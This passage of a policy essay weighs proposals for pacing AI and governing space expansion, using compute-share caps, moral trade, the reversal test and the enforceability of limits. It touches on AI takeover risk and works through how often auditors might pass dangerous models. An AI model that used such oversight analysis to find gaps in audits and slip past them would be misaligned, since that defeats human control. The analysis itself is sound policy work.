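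The delay is some evidence that a company will give up time to meet a safety standard. But a company that sets its own standard can also lower it. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees, who could make a lowered standard harder to hide.

### Reserves, trial steps and bargains

A fixed share is easier to check than a claim about safety. The one-eighth rule for the solar system sets such a share, and Larsen and Dean (2026) propose one for AI in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would use at most 15 per cent of their computing power for research to make models more capable, and independent auditors would verify this. In their example, a company starts at 64 per cent. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year, which they think is probably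 too little to prevent an AI takeover.

Unlike an untouched asteroid, reserved computing power needn't sit idle, because companies can use it to serve customers or study safety. But auditors would have to decide which research counts towards the limit, and the right share is a guess for both computing power and asteroids.

Taking reversible steps before irreversible ones lets people learn from small mistakes. However, a shutdown order that works on ten machines on the Moon might fail on ten billion around the Sun. Several reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible one. For example, a government can revoke any single mining licence, but after 50 years whole cities may depend on the mines.

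Bargains can help groups that will never agree, such as the animal welfarists and deep ecologists. Ord's *Moral Trade* compares such deals to two children swapping packed lunches. In an example from a forum's entry on *Moral trade*, Greg wants Paul to become a vegetarian, and Paul wants Greg to give more to the poor. Paul gives up meat, and in return Greg gives 1 per cent of his income to charity.

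Clause C could include such a bargain. People who want to profit from space soon could get mining licences, and in return they would support the restrictions on interstellar probes. Opponents of expansion who mainly fear that it will spread suffering might gladly accept, since they care much more about the probes than about mining.

These bargains need trust, because Greg can't easily tell whether Paul would have given up meat anyway. If such payments became common, some people might also take up bad habits in order to be paid to give them up. Animals and later generations can't bargain at all, so a deal could harm them even if both parties approve of it.

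### Would less be better?

Any number in the redraft could reflect only attachment to the way things are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. About 60 per cent of those with reliable service preferred to keep it, and fewer than 6 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. The customers with unreliable service were just as attached to theirs.

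Bostrom and Ord propose asking people who think it would be bad to increase something whether it would be good to reduce it. Anyone who thinks both changes would be bad should explain why the present amount happens to be best. Few possible amounts can be better than all the amounts near them, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

Suppose a finance minister opposes raising economic growth from 3 to 4 per cent because of the damage to nature, and opposes lowering it to 2 per cent because of the harm to the poor. She needs a reason to think the balance is right at 3 per cent. Someone who would welcome a change to 2 or 4 per cent doesn't need such a reason.

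The same test applies to a stationary state. People who want output to stay at today's level must explain why it shouldn't be 10% higher or lower. Herman Daly could answer that the right level is whatever nature can sustain. But people have already breached seven planetary boundaries, so this answer supports using less energy and material than today.

The minister might answer that changing course is costly, since pensions and mortgages depend on expected growth. Bostrom and Ord's second test, which addresses such replies, can be adapted to growth. Suppose a lasting shortage of engineers cuts growth to 2 per cent, and a better patent law restores it to 3. Years later the shortage ends, and growth is about to rise to 4 per cent. If the minister wouldn't repeal the law to keep growth at 3, she was probably objecting to the change itself when she opposed 4 per cent. An environmentalist who would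 repeal it objects to faster growth itself.

Neither test shows which direction is better. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the first is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide range is more likely to contain a best point. That test therefore gives little reason to expect that growth of 30 per cent a year after AGI would be better than 3 per cent.

### How a redraft can fail

Some limits are impossible to enforce. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (June 2026) reported Anthropic's view that a pause in AI development would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. The 30 per cent reserve in clause C is much harder to enforce, because no inspector could reach most of those stars in time. Holmström's model assumes that the later chooser will obey the cap. If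 settlers would ignore it, the launch is the last decision that people on Earth control, and they should judge it as if there were no reserve.

Other conditions, such as "as fast as safety allows" in the original clause B, are so vague that every project passes. Under some proposals for slowing AI, a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before using it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement under heavy pressure to let development continue, so they could approve dangerous models. Westover adds that such rules might stop development for too long.

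Suppose that 20 per cent of models are dangerous, and that auditors pass 99 per cent of the safe ones and 95 per cent of the dangerous ones. About 19 per cent of the models that pass are dangerous, so passing is almost no evidence that a model is safe. If auditors passed only 10 per cent of the dangerous ones, about 2.5 per cent of the models that pass would be dangerous. A government can estimate these rates by giving auditors models with known faults.

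The most troubling failure is to bind later people because of our own mistake. When economists call the later chooser biased, they mean only that her aims in the model differ from ours. The US Constitution prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out amending that provision until then. Congress banned the trade as soon as the limit expired. An expiry date can therefore limit the damage from a bad rule, though it also ends the protection a good rule provides.

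People disagree about how far to trust later generations to lift a limit on AI. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would scare off investors and might mean nobody ever builds superintelligence. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely, because people won't forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out your burning clothes in case you never get warm again. Her argument that people will want to restart is convincing, but it is less reassuring if the restrictions give a small group the power to stop them.

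### The value judgements that remain

Clause A still puts self-government above other aims. Someone who thought a wise dictator would produce a better future would want the assembly to be free to appoint one.

Clause B still weighs the needs of poor people against damage to nature, and it lets the poor come first even where their growth destroys forests. Someone who agrees with Rolston that species matter for their own sake might reject that exemption.

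The choice in clause C lies mainly in the voting rule. Requiring three-quarters of the assembly to agree makes staying home the default, which suits people who worry more about creating victims than about happy lives that never begin. A simple majority would favour expansion more, but it wouldn't be neutral either.

Clause D leaves the weights to voters. This treats people alive now as the judges of improvement, although many of the results will affect animals and later generations, who have no vote.
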